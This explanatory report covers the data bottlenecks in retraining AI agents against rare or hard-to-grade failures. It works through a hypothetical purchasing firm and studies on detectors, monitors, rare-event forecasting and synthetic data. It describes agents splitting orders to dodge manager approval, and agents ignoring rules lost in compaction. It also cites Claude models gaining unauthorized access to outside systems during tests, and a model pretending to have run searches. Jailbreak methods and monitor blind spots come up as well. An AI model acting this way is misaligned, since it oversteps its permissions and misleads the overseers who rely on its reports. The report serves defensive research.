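# Data bottlenecks in retraining AI agents against rare, subtle or hard-to-grade failures

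## What data does corrective training need, and which failures do not supply it?

Corrective training, or retraining, is the further training of an existing AI model to remove a known unwanted behavior. Much of the current interest in it concerns AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task by reasoning in text, calling tools such as a browser or a payment system, reading the results and acting again. Today they are mostly large language models with software around them. An agent acts on behalf of a principal, the person or organization that sets what it should do. An episode is one complete run of an agent on a task, including its reasoning, tool calls and results, and a transcript is the written record of an episode. A principal who finds something objectionable in the transcripts can train the model on examples until the behavior goes away. This requires examples, and some failures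 supply hardly any. They may be very rare, appear only late in long episodes, or be lapses of judgment that human graders cannot reliably see.

An employer can manage a wayward employee through pay, promotion, instructions and dismissal. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that performance pay cannot readily apply to an AI agent, because the agent has no self-interest for a bonus to engage and the trouble is often one of competence anyway. Instructions can also be given to AI agents, and a sensible principal tries them first, but agents sometimes fail in spite of them. The principal also has some access to the agent's dispositions, which an employer lacks with an employee. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that anyone who delegates bargaining to a human must accept the delegate's preferences more or less as they are, whereas someone who delegates to an AI agent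 can in principle choose its preferences quite flexibly.

A principal cannot directly set an AI agent to respect approval limits. The principal supplies data, and a training algorithm uses it to adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output), which changes the agent's dispositions. Hadfield and Koh compare the reward that a designer specifies to an incomplete contract. Nobody can write one that covers every contingency, so nobody can be sure what the trained agent is optimizing. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) base their economic theory of AI agents on the assumption that the designer does not know the agent's preferences, since these emerge as by-products of training.

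### Three training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good answers. Someone collects prompts from the task and writes or selects a good answer to each, so the data contain no bad answers. Training then adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce each answer, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For a prompt *q* and a target answer *y*₁ … *y*_N, it lowers the sum of −log p(*y*ₙ | *q*, *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁), where each term is large when the model gives the next token a low probability. For an agent, the prompt is everything in front of the model when it acts, possibly hours of history, and the answer is its next action.

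The amount of data needed can be small. OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples, reports improvements with 50 to 100, and advises rethinking the task before adding more if 50 good examples have no effect.

Training on preference pairs uses bad answers as well as good ones. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, labeled to show which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, which predicts the answers people will prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the pairs, without a reward model, but *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that it still needs a preferred and a rejected answer for every prompt. The pairs are also fixed in advance, because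 DPO draws no new answers from the model during training, as *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) explains. Developers therefore need an example of the failure, or a good imitation of one, before training begins. OpenAI recommends running supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on some of the preferred answers before DPO.

Reinforcement learning (RL) against a grader needs no answers written in advance. A grader is whoever or whatever scores outputs for training: a person, a rule, or another model. The model produces several answers to each prompt, the grader scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For agents this usually takes place in an RL environment, a task setting with an automatic score. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm that *WildTrace* (2026) describes, the model answers each prompt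 several times and the algorithm judges each answer against its own group:

advantage of answer *i* = (score of *i* − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Answers that score above the group's average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. If every answer in the group earns the same score, none is above or below the average, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide likewise says that a model already scoring at the absolute minimum or maximum will not benefit. The guide also warns against tasks on which conscientious experts, working independently, reach different answers.

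### Four ingredients

The training algorithm determines what form the data must take, as *Fixing It in Post* (2025) notes for preference and reinforcement methods. Whatever the form, correcting a known failure requires finding four things.

1. Situations in which the failure arises. Prompts that the model already handles well teach it little, whichever method the principal uses.
2. A better alternative. For SFT and DPO somebody writes or selects it. In RL the model has to hit on it unaided at least some of the time, because the algorithm can only reinforce what the model produces.
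3. A label or score that separates the two. SFT seems to do without one, but whoever picked the good answers has already done the judging.
4. Untouched cases for a held-out test, meaning a test whose cases stay out of the training and out of the choice between training methods.

Test cases kept out of training are the easiest data to overlook, because training runs without them. OpenAI tells developers to set them aside before training starts. The model must also have room to improve on them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents built on Anthropic's model Claude to mitigate ten failures that already had benchmarks. They included a safety benchmark only if it had at least 25 gradable samples and the model scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on it before corrective training. With fewer samples, noise can hide a real gain, and a model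 that starts near the top of the scale has little room to improve.

### A firm with purchasing agents

A hypothetical firm uses AI agents for its purchasing. The agents compare offers, place orders, process invoices, write to suppliers and draft memos on supplier risk, and together they run 1 million episodes a month. Orders above $10,000 need a manager's approval.

Whether such a firm can retrain its agents depends partly on whose model it uses. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to organizations that had never used it, and according to its *Deprecations* page, even active customers can't start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* page still lists the method for OpenAI's o4-mini model, with GPT-5 in private preview. Firms can also download and modify open-weight models. Suppose the firm has one of these options, or a developer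 willing to do the training, and lacks only the data.

Some failures readily supply the data that corrective training needs. Suppose a firm's agents use the wrong invoice format in 2% of episodes, or 20,000 cases a month. A simple rule catches every case, and a script or a clerk can produce the corrected invoice. The firm trains on a few hundred cases and tests on a thousand held-out episodes. If errors on the test fall from about 20 to one, the correction worked on that kind of case. OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide recommends supervised fine-tuning for uses that include producing output in a fixed format.

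Failure A is rare. An agent needs $16,000 worth of laptops and places two $8,000 orders on the same day, so no manager sees the total. This happens in 5 of every million episodes, which makes the failure rate (the share of episodes in which the unwanted behavior occurs) 0.0005%. The firm has 5 cases a month, or 60 a year if it finds them all. Sixty is within the range where OpenAI reports gains from SFT, but training on a full year's cases would leave none for testing. The better action is clear (one order, sent for approval), and a person with the transcript can usually label the case in a minute.

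Reinforcement learning works worse than SFT on failure A. If the firm draws training prompts from its ordinary work and the model answers each one 8 times, about one group in 25,000 will contain a split order. In every other group, all 8 answers will get the same grade on this point. Choosing prompts just above the limit would help, but the agents already send most of those orders for approval as they should. An ordinary sample of the firm's episodes would also be useless as a held-out test, because the agents behave correctly on 99.9995% of them before corrective training, far above the 90% ceiling that Chen and colleagues set.

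In Failure B, the firm tells an agent at the outset not to deal with a certain supplier, but after days of work the agent asks that supplier for a quote. This forgetting often happens because a language model can take in only so much text at once. When an episode's history exceeds that limit, the software running the agent replaces the older part with a summary, a step engineers call compaction, and the summary may leave out the restriction.

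Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether seven models would still follow a standing rule after the software compacted the session history. Each session opened with the rule, continued with harmless work until compaction, and ended with a request that would break the rule. When the rule was still in view, none of the models broke it in 189 episodes. After one compaction they broke it in 30% of episodes, and the violation rate for a rule against purchases above $100 rose by 43 percentage points. The sessions were short, the summaries were deliberately tight, and rules placed in a protected system message did not decay, so the 30% does not estimate the rate a real firm would see. Still, the violations seem to come from compaction removing the rule, because they stayed at zero where the compacted history still contained it. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) also reports no loss of control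 in any of five models when the summary kept the constraints. Longer tasks give such lapses more room. In more than 3,100 agent runs, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, found that memory failures and planning errors come to dominate as tasks lengthen.

The firm can easily label the offense by checking every message against its list of barred suppliers, but the step that needs correcting may be a summary written two days earlier. When Chen crossed summaries from one model with decisions by another, violations depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. Training on the last step alone would penalize the agent for breaking a rule it no longer had. *T1* (2026), an account of reinforcement learning on long tasks in a computer terminal, describes a training campaign in which a configuration mismatch made 98.3% of full-summary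 attempts fail. The agents repeated finished work while the run kept producing trajectories and rewards, and optimizing on those trajectories could not restore the missing history. Each new example of failure B, like each test case, also takes days of agent time.

Failure C is hard to grade. The agents' memos on supplier risk favor suppliers the firm already uses, and the reviewers do not notice. Every memo reads well and cites real facts. A grader who reads one memo at a time cannot detect the bias, which shows only across memos, when an existing supplier and a newcomer with equivalent records receive different ratings. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) defines a similar failure in personal shopping agents: the expected price of what the agent recommends is higher when the buyer's data suggest wealth than when they suggest the opposite, even if the buyer has asked the agent not to do this. The definition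 requires only a systematic difference between outputs, not intent.

Failure C thus supplies plenty of situations but lacks the label, and the other ingredients depend on that label. If reviewers cannot tell a slanted memo from a fair one, they cannot select fair memos for SFT, order preference pairs correctly, or score a held-out test. OpenAI's check on whether experts agree would not help much, because reviewers who share a blind spot agree with one another. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry about the same problem on a larger scale, where hard-to-supervise tasks in AI safety research could produce compelling but badly misleading assessments even if no agent set out to deceive.

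| Failure | Situations | Better alternative | Label or score | Untouched test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong invoice format | 20,000 a month | Easy to produce | A rule | Plenty |
| A: split order | 5 a month, if found | Easy to state | Easy once found | Almost none left over |
| B: barred supplier contacted | Days of work for each | Clear for the last step, unclear for earlier ones | Easy at the end, but does not locate the faulty step | Days of work for each |
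| C: slanted risk memo | Plenty | Unknown while reviewers miss the slant | Missing or wrong | Plenty, but nobody can score them |

The shortages can also combine. Suppose the memos lean toward existing suppliers only when the supplier is close to insolvency, and only in reviews that run for a week. The firm would then have a handful of cases a year, each expensive to reproduce, and no reviewer who could pick them out. I don't expect many real failures to fit neatly into just one of A, B and C, and the division is useful mainly for deciding which ingredient to look for first.

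A failure can also be too new or too rare for any test of it to exist. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their method, because their automated researchers have nothing to optimize without a benchmark. Some failures have no benchmark because they first appear in the most capable models, or because they were too minor in weaker models to justify building one. Anthropic makes the same point in its summary of the work. The purchasing firm knows about split orders because somebody noticed one. If its agents began letting contracts renew automatically to avoid negotiating, they would still pass every test the firm has.

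## How many episodes must be checked to find a rare failure?

The purchasing firm needs several dozen split orders before it can train its agents to stop placing them, and the agents place 5 in every million episodes. If somebody could recognize each case on sight, the failure rate alone would determine how many episodes the firm has to check. In practice the firm needs a detector, and for a failure this rare, nearly all of the work is checking the detector's false alarms.

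### Counting with a perfect reviewer

When a failure occurs at rate *p*, collecting *k* examples takes about *k*/*p* episodes on average. Finding one split order therefore takes about 200,000 episodes. Collecting fifty, the low end of the range where OpenAI reports gains from supervised fine-tuning, takes 10 million episodes, or ten months of the firm's work. Collecting fifty more for a held-out test takes another ten months. The wait for fifty cases typically varies by chance by about 14% (one part in √50), or roughly six weeks, in either direction.

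The firm can read fewer episodes by checking only those where the failure is likely. Suppose all 5 monthly cases fall among the 20,000 episodes that involve purchases worth between $10,000 and $20,000. The firm would then read an average of 4,000 episodes to find each case, instead of 200,000. It would still find only 5 cases a month, and it would miss any agent that splits a $28,000 purchase three ways.

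Often a principal checks some episodes and finds nothing. At failure rate *p*, the chance that *n* episodes are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is close to e^(−*np*). The 95% upper bound on the rate is the highest *p* at which a clean run would still have a 5% chance of happening:

e^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *np* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean episodes, the firm can say that the rate is probably below 0.03%, which still allows 300 split orders a month, 60 times the true number. Lowering the bound to 5 per million takes 600,000 clean episodes, and the same calculation gives the number needed to confirm a fix. A clean sample also can't show which of two rare failures is more common. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when a probability is well below 1/*n*, the observed rate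 in *n* samples is almost always zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

Both rules assume that the episodes are independent, that they resemble the agents' future work and that the reviewer catches every failure. If the reviewer catches only 90% of failures, the bound becomes 3.3/*n*. If the reviewer cannot detect some kind of failure, no number of clean episodes can bound its rate.

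Noticing a kind of failure that nobody has described yet takes more than one case. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) calculated how rare a new failure they could rule out for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with a sample of about 700,000 items from real use. They assumed that their audit would detect a new kind of misbehavior once it had occurred ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. To keep the total chance of missing one below 5%, they could rule out only new failures with a rate of at least 2.86 per 100,000, or about 20 cases in the sample. The rule of three would have given 0.43 per 100,000. Failure A, at 0.5 per 100,000, would occur three or four times in such a sample, and the audit could easily miss it.

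Williams and colleagues also describe a way to collect episodes faster than ordinary use supplies them. They take real conversations with an existing model, cut each one off before an answer, and have a new model answer instead. The purchasing firm could replay old purchases the same way, with simulated suppliers and databases, as many times as its budget allows. Replaying does not make failures more common, however, and Williams and colleagues warn that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in 1 million simulated ones. Replays can also give the wrong failure rate. In one misbehavior, the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate in real use was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this gap to differences between the simulated and live environments.

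### When a detector does the reading

At ten minutes each, reading a month's million transcripts would take about 167,000 hours. The firm therefore uses a detector, which could be a rule, a small classifier or another language model, and people review only what it flags. Two numbers describe the detector. Recall is the share of real failures that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless episodes that it flags by mistake. With recall *R*, false-positive rate *F* and failure rate *p*, a batch of *n* episodes yields *npR* true flags and *n*(1 − *p*)*F* false ones. The precision, meaning the share of flagged episodes that are real failures, is then

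precision = *pR* ÷ (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) uses this formula to show that precision falls sharply as the event becomes rarer, even when accuracy and recall are high.

Suppose the firm's detector has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In a month it flags, on average, 4.5 of the 5 split orders and about 1,000 harmless episodes, so its precision is about 0.45%. A reviewer who can see both orders can label a case in a minute, but each flag points to only one transcript, and finding the day's other orders and the reasons for them brings the review to about ten minutes. Reviewing the month's flags then takes 167 hours, or 37 hours for each real example. At that rate, collecting fifty examples would take one person close to a year of full-time work.

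For a failure this rare, precision is roughly *pR*/*F*, so the false-positive rate matters much more than recall. Perfect recall would only reduce the time from 37 hours to about 33, while halving the false positives would cut it in half. For half of its flags to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 4 or 5 episodes in a million.

Existing detectors fall far short of that. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests detectors meant to catch agents that an attacker has taken over. One has an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it ranks a random attack above a random harmless episode 88% of the time. With the alarm threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, its precision is 7.6% when 2% of episodes are attacks, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. When 0.1% of episodes are attacks, precision falls to 0.4%. These figures imply a false-positive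 rate of around 20%. At that rate, the purchasing firm would get 200,000 false flags a month and 4 real ones.

The choice of harmless episodes affects the result as much as the number of attacks does. The same detector's precision at 2% is 11.7% when all the harmless episodes are ordinary, and 3.9% when all of them are hard cases that are easy to mistake for attacks. A firm has its own hard cases, such as two departments that each order $8,000 worth of laptops on the same day. If it tests its detector mainly on routine invoices, it will overestimate the detector's precision. Recall may also fall short of its target. Another detector in the study had a threshold chosen for 80% recall but reached only 68% on the test data.

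Split orders are easier to search for than hijackings, because the firm can query its order database for same-day orders that each fall below $10,000 and together exceed it. This search might well reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but it finds only the pattern the firm had in mind, so it misses an agent that places the second order the next morning.

A second filter can remove most of the false flags before people see them. It might be a language model that reads each flagged transcript together with the day's other orders. If it removes 98% of the false flags and keeps 90% of the true ones, 20 false flags and about 4 real failures remain, and the review time per example drops from 37 hours to one.

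| | Detector alone | With a filter that removes 98% of false flags | With a filter that removes 70% of false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures kept per month | 4.5 | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| False flags left per month | 1,000 | 20 | 300 |
| Precision | 0.45% | 17% | 1.3% |
| Review time per month | 167 hours | 4 hours | 51 hours |
| Review time per real example | 37 hours | 1 hour | 12.5 hours |

The 70% column is there because the firm could easily misjudge its filter. The false flags that reach the filter are harmless episodes that already looked like split orders to the detector, so a filter that rejects 98% of ordinary episodes may reject far fewer of these, especially if it looks for the same clues as the detector. Each step also misses some split orders, and a later step cannot recover a case that an earlier one dropped. After both steps the firm finds 81% of them, or about 49 of the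 60 it has in a year.

The firm also has no good way to check the 90% recall that these calculations assume. If it tests the detector on 5 known split orders and the detector flags all 5, the true recall could still be as low as 55%, since a detector with that recall would pass the test 5% of the time. Searching the unflagged episodes for missed cases works even less well, because there is only one for every 2 million. Cases found independently of the detector are more helpful. According to the trade news site IT Brief UK, OpenAI ran a monitor for five months over tens of millions of transcripts from its internal coding agents, and it flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. Such reports provide a check on recall, but only for failures that people notice without a monitor.

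The monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and no highest-severity alerts from real conversations. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the rule of three puts the rate of highest-severity alerts below about 1 in 7 million. That bound covers only serious misbehavior that the monitor can recognize.

### A search through 481 million transcripts

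Searching only the episodes most likely to contain a rare failure can find some cases but miss others. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three of the incidents. To work quickly, it had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The set contained the fourth incident, from January 2026.

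Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many with no connection to cybersecurity. The first stage checked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and escalated 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed these in a second stage and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The narrow scan had found one incident per 47,000 transcripts, and the wide one found one per 120 million. The incidents involved seven runs, so about 1 in 1.3 million of the escalated transcripts came from an incident. At ten minutes each, people would have needed 1.5 million hours to read the escalated transcripts. The first stage screened for internet access, not break-ins, so a flag that led nowhere was not necessarily a mistake, but it still had to go through the second stage.

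The finding that there were no other severe cases is only as reliable as the recall of both stages. The scan found all four known incidents again, but this is limited evidence of high recall. A scan with 47% recall would find all four 5% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these incidents looked like when it ran the scan. A monitor can also miss a failure because it accepts the model's stated reasons.

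### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A principal might also try to estimate a rare failure's rate without waiting for it to occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study from Anthropic, does this by measuring each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that a fresh answer to the query shows the unwanted behavior. A query that draws a bad answer once in 10,000 tries will nearly always look safe in an ordinary pass/fail test, but its elicitation probability of 0.01% can still be used in a forecast.

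The method has four steps.

1. Sample some queries, between 100 and 1,000 in most of the experiments, from the same source as the queries the model will face in deployment, and measure each one's elicitation probability *p*.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(share of queries that score at least ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.
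4. Extend the line until the share is 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries in deployment, and convert the score there back into a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest query among *n*.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. In effect, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log *p* for the riskiest query by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ *p* has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. The forecast is 10^(−2.67), about 1 in 460, for 10,000 queries and about 1 in 60 for 100,000.

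Jones and colleagues tested this mostly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. For forecasts of the riskiest query, across all settings, 72% came that close. The average error for these was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some must have been far off. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. In a test on power-seeking and similar choices, forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, but the test used synthetic multiple-choice questions, and a model may behave differently when it acts on its own.

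Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting the temperature further down. The prediction fails if the temperature follows a different pattern below the deepest reading, and the method can likewise fail if the ten highest scores do not yet come from the extreme tail. The method also assumes that deployment queries follow the same distribution as the test queries, which may not hold when adversaries adapt or users find new uses. The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would require billions of queries.

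The purchasing firm would find this forecast harder to make. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific answer directly from the model in a single pass. A split order has no fixed wording and takes several steps, so the firm would have to rerun whole episodes and count the split orders. Replaying 1,000 randomly chosen purchases 100 times each makes 100,000 episodes, in which the firm should expect half a split order on average, but fitting the line requires ten purchases with scores above the minimum. The forecast becomes feasible only if the firm already knows which purchases are likely to lead agents to split orders, and finding those is much of the search problem.

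Newer methods need fewer samples because they make the failure more common on purpose and then correct for it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activations to produce an unsafe version and sample its answers. They weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the unsafe version, so an answer that the unsafe version is 100 times as likely to write counts as one-hundredth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model. The method needs access to the model's weights and relies on another model to judge harm, and they tested it only on single questions, not on agents.

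Their results also show that a rare-failure estimate depends heavily on exact wording. For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully 5 times in a trillion. For the most dangerous of 25 paraphrases, none written as an attack, the estimate was 15 times in 10,000. A firm that measured the failure rate on one phrasing of a purchase request would therefore learn little about the rate on another.

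Another family of methods breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If 1 in 10 prompts produces a long answer, 1 in 10 of those produces a very long one, and 1 in 10 of those produces an absurdly long one, the probability of an absurdly long answer is 1 in 1,000, and no step needs a large sample. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce runaway or repetitive text. The method needs as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the model's internals. However, their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they say the results should not be read as rates in real use. The method also needs a graded measure of severity. Answer length is one, but an agent either splits an order or doesn't, so the firm would have to invent a measure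 of how close the agent came to splitting one.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, but only for very small models and a single event, a particular token being the model's top choice. They find that an estimator that tends to overestimate does better when missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm, while their own method often does better when the two errors matter equally.

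Forecasts can help a principal decide where to look. Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose which of two models should generate test queries on a fixed budget. The forecast picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the same one. When the two differed by more than a factor of 100, it picked the better model 79% of the time.

A forecast does not supply a real failure to train on. If the firm had a perfect forecast of 5 split orders next month, it would know how much money was at risk and whether hiring reviewers was worth it, but it would still have to find the 5 among a million episodes. Jones and colleagues forecast the risk of queries that nobody has drawn yet, so there is no transcript to label. Angell and colleagues do obtain harmful answers, but from a model that they altered to misbehave, so the answers may not show how the original model fails.

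## Can a few known failures be turned into a training set?

The purchasing firm's detector and filter find about four real split orders a month, and the firm needs several dozen. One option is to make more examples from the ones it has. A language model writes variations on each seed example (a real, confirmed failure), a filter discards the bad ones, and somebody adds the right action to the rest. Training examples written by a model are called synthetic data. The other option is to test the firm's agents on invented purchases, to find failures before they happen in real ones. Most of the research concerns failures that are visible in a single exchange, such as a chatbot's bad answer to one question. Split orders come close to this, since an agent can place both orders within minutes of reading the request.

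### Multiplying examples for a detector

A firm with a few known failures might first use them to build a better detector. One kind is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a text. In the simplest version, the probe's score is a weighted sum of those numbers. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, a study from the research organization FAR.AI, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested how well such probes work with only 1 to 10 positive examples. One task was to recognize spam emails. The other was to recognize dishonest answers, in which a model under pressure from the user contradicts the answer it gave to a neutral question.

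Harmless examples are easy to collect, so Tyagi and Heimersheim compared training on equal numbers of positive and harmless examples with training on a large stock of harmless ones (1,750 emails or 340 answers). For the five best probes, the extra harmless examples raised the AUROC by about 0.05 on both tasks. This gain nearly disappeared with 50 or more positive examples. It also did not clearly carry over when the email probes were tested on spam text messages, where the AUROC rose by 0.012 but recall fell by 0.031. Still, a firm with four split orders and a million ordinary episodes should train its probe on far more than four ordinary episodes.

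They then had a small model, GPT-4o mini, write more spam. It saw the real emails and everything it had written so far, and was told to vary the structure as well as the wording. Adding one synthetic email for each real one raised the best probes' recall by about 0.10 at a 1% false-positive rate, roughly as much as doubling the number of real emails. Expanding the set tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse, especially when there were very few real emails. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes began to pick up the generator's style. When they read the synthetic emails, they found that some were very similar to each other, even though the program had rejected exact duplicates.

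If split orders behaved like spam, four seeds would be about as useful as eight, which would save the firm a month of searching. But spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, and an agent's reasons for splitting an order may not be. A 1% false-positive rate would also give the firm 10,000 false flags a month, so the probe could only be one of several stages.

Earlier work got much more out of a single seed. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied jailbreaks, techniques for extracting harmful information from a model trained to withhold it. In their main test, the defender saw one successful example of each of six attack strategies. A language model summarized how each example worked, then wrote 1,000 imitations of it aimed at other harmful requests. The best of five defenses used the imitations and ordinary user queries to fine-tune a classifier that screens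 prompts before the main model answers them. It reduced the success rate of the same strategies by 99.6%, and of altered versions by 93.6%. One altered version used Morse code instead of a Caesar cipher.

When Peng and colleagues filled the training set with copies of the single example, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average. When they used 1,000 imitations per strategy instead, the rate was 1.3%. Both training sets were the same size, so the improvement came from the variety of the imitations.

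The two studies reach different conclusions about how far a few seed examples can be extended, and differences in their setups may explain why. The jailbreak imitations kept the attack technique and varied the harmful request, which is the part that should vary. The classifier could also recognize many unsafe prompts before the extra training, whereas the spam probes were trained from scratch. The altered attacks were also still similar to the seeds. Even so, a defense based on text-matching rules did well against the original strategies, but its performance dropped much more than the classifier's on the altered ones.

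Defenses against jailbreaks have since improved. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that experts had spent over 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of its constitutional classifiers, a later filtering system, without finding a universal jailbreak. Peng and colleagues recommend patching after the fact mainly when each failure does little harm, because the developer then has time to respond. A split order does little harm, but a filter on prompts would not stop one, because a request for $16,000 worth of laptops is harmless. The developer has to change how the agent handles the request.

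### From one example to a retrained model

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes a system, built in Anthropic's fellowship program, that automates the whole cycle from one bad answer to a retrained model. AI agents write the data, run the training and read the results. The system works in five steps.

1. **Describe the failure.** The system starts from one query and the target model's bad answer. A model breaks the failure down and forms a first hypothesis about how the query brings it about.
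2. **Vary the hypothesis.** An agent proposes new kinds of query, each at most two changes in topic or structure away from an earlier one. For each kind, the system generates 20 queries that should trigger the failure and 20 harmless counterparts.
3. **Measure and repeat.** The system records how often the target model fails on the first set and how often it is overly defensive on the second. The agent sees these rates before it proposes the next batch. Ten rounds of five or six hypotheses produce between 2,000 and 2,400 queries.
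4. **Split the data by hypothesis.** Most hypotheses go to training and validation. The agent sets aside about a tenth for a final test, choosing ones that differ markedly from the rest, so a reworded training query cannot turn up in that test.
5. **Retrain and adjust.** A second agent runs supervised fine-tuning on the generated data mixed with ordinary training data. After each run it changes the mix, the weight of each hypothesis and the training settings. It aims for a failure rate below 5% and a loss of at most 1% on tests of general ability, with as few overly defensive answers as possible.

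The harmless counterparts keep the model from overcorrecting. In the experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily, some queries had a user reject a correct answer, while their counterparts had a user rightly reject a wrong one. A model that learned never to back down would do well on the first kind and badly on the second. The ordinary data guard against catastrophic forgetting, in which retraining destroys abilities unrelated to the failure.

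Zhang and colleagues tested A3 mainly on Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct, a small open-weight model, with three failures: sycophancy, political bias and a layered type of jailbreak. On sycophancy hypotheses the agent had held out, the retrained model failed 5.3% of the time and overcorrected 1.1% of the time. On a sycophancy benchmark written by other researchers, its failure rate fell only from 68% to 42%. The two tests use different questions, but the size of the gap suggests that an agent's own held-out hypotheses are an easier test than questions written by others. The score on an outside benchmark of political neutrality rose from 45.7% to 70.4%, and general ability barely changed in either experiment.

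Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler pipeline on the jailbreaks. It generated ten times as many prompts as it needed, kept the tenth that drew the worst answers, corrected those answers and trained on them. The resulting model still failed on 12.7% of the set-aside queries and 19% of the validation queries. They say A3 did better because it uses earlier results to choose what to write next and keeps adjusting the training mix.

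A3 did much less for a second model, Llama-3.1-8B Instruct. The training settings that suited Qwen cut Llama's score on one general ability test from 46% to 12%. Devoting 85% of the training to ordinary data avoided this drop, but A3 then reduced the sycophancy failure rate by only a little more than 2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers put such corrections into their general training data instead of training a finished model further, but a firm that buys its model cannot add to that data.

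All three of these failures were common in response to the right kind of question. A3 depends on failures being common because it uses measured failure rates to decide where to look next. If the target model answers each of 20 queries once and never fails, the true rate could still be 14%. In the price range where the purchasing firm's agents split orders, they do so in 5 of 20,000 episodes, or 0.025%. A hypothesis would have to raise this rate 200-fold, to 5%, for 20 tries to produce even one failure on average.

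*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) starts from a log of answers that a person or a model has already judged. The logs in its tests contained between 395 and 2,740 failures. The system groups the failures by type and sets aside those that training cannot fix, such as ambiguous inputs. It then writes new inputs for each remaining group and checks that the deployed model fails on them too, so that one odd case does not become a training target. The new training set combines corrected failures, similar inputs that call for a different answer, and some of the model's earlier training data. The system accepts the retrained model only if a regression test finds that no more than two previously correct answers are now wrong.

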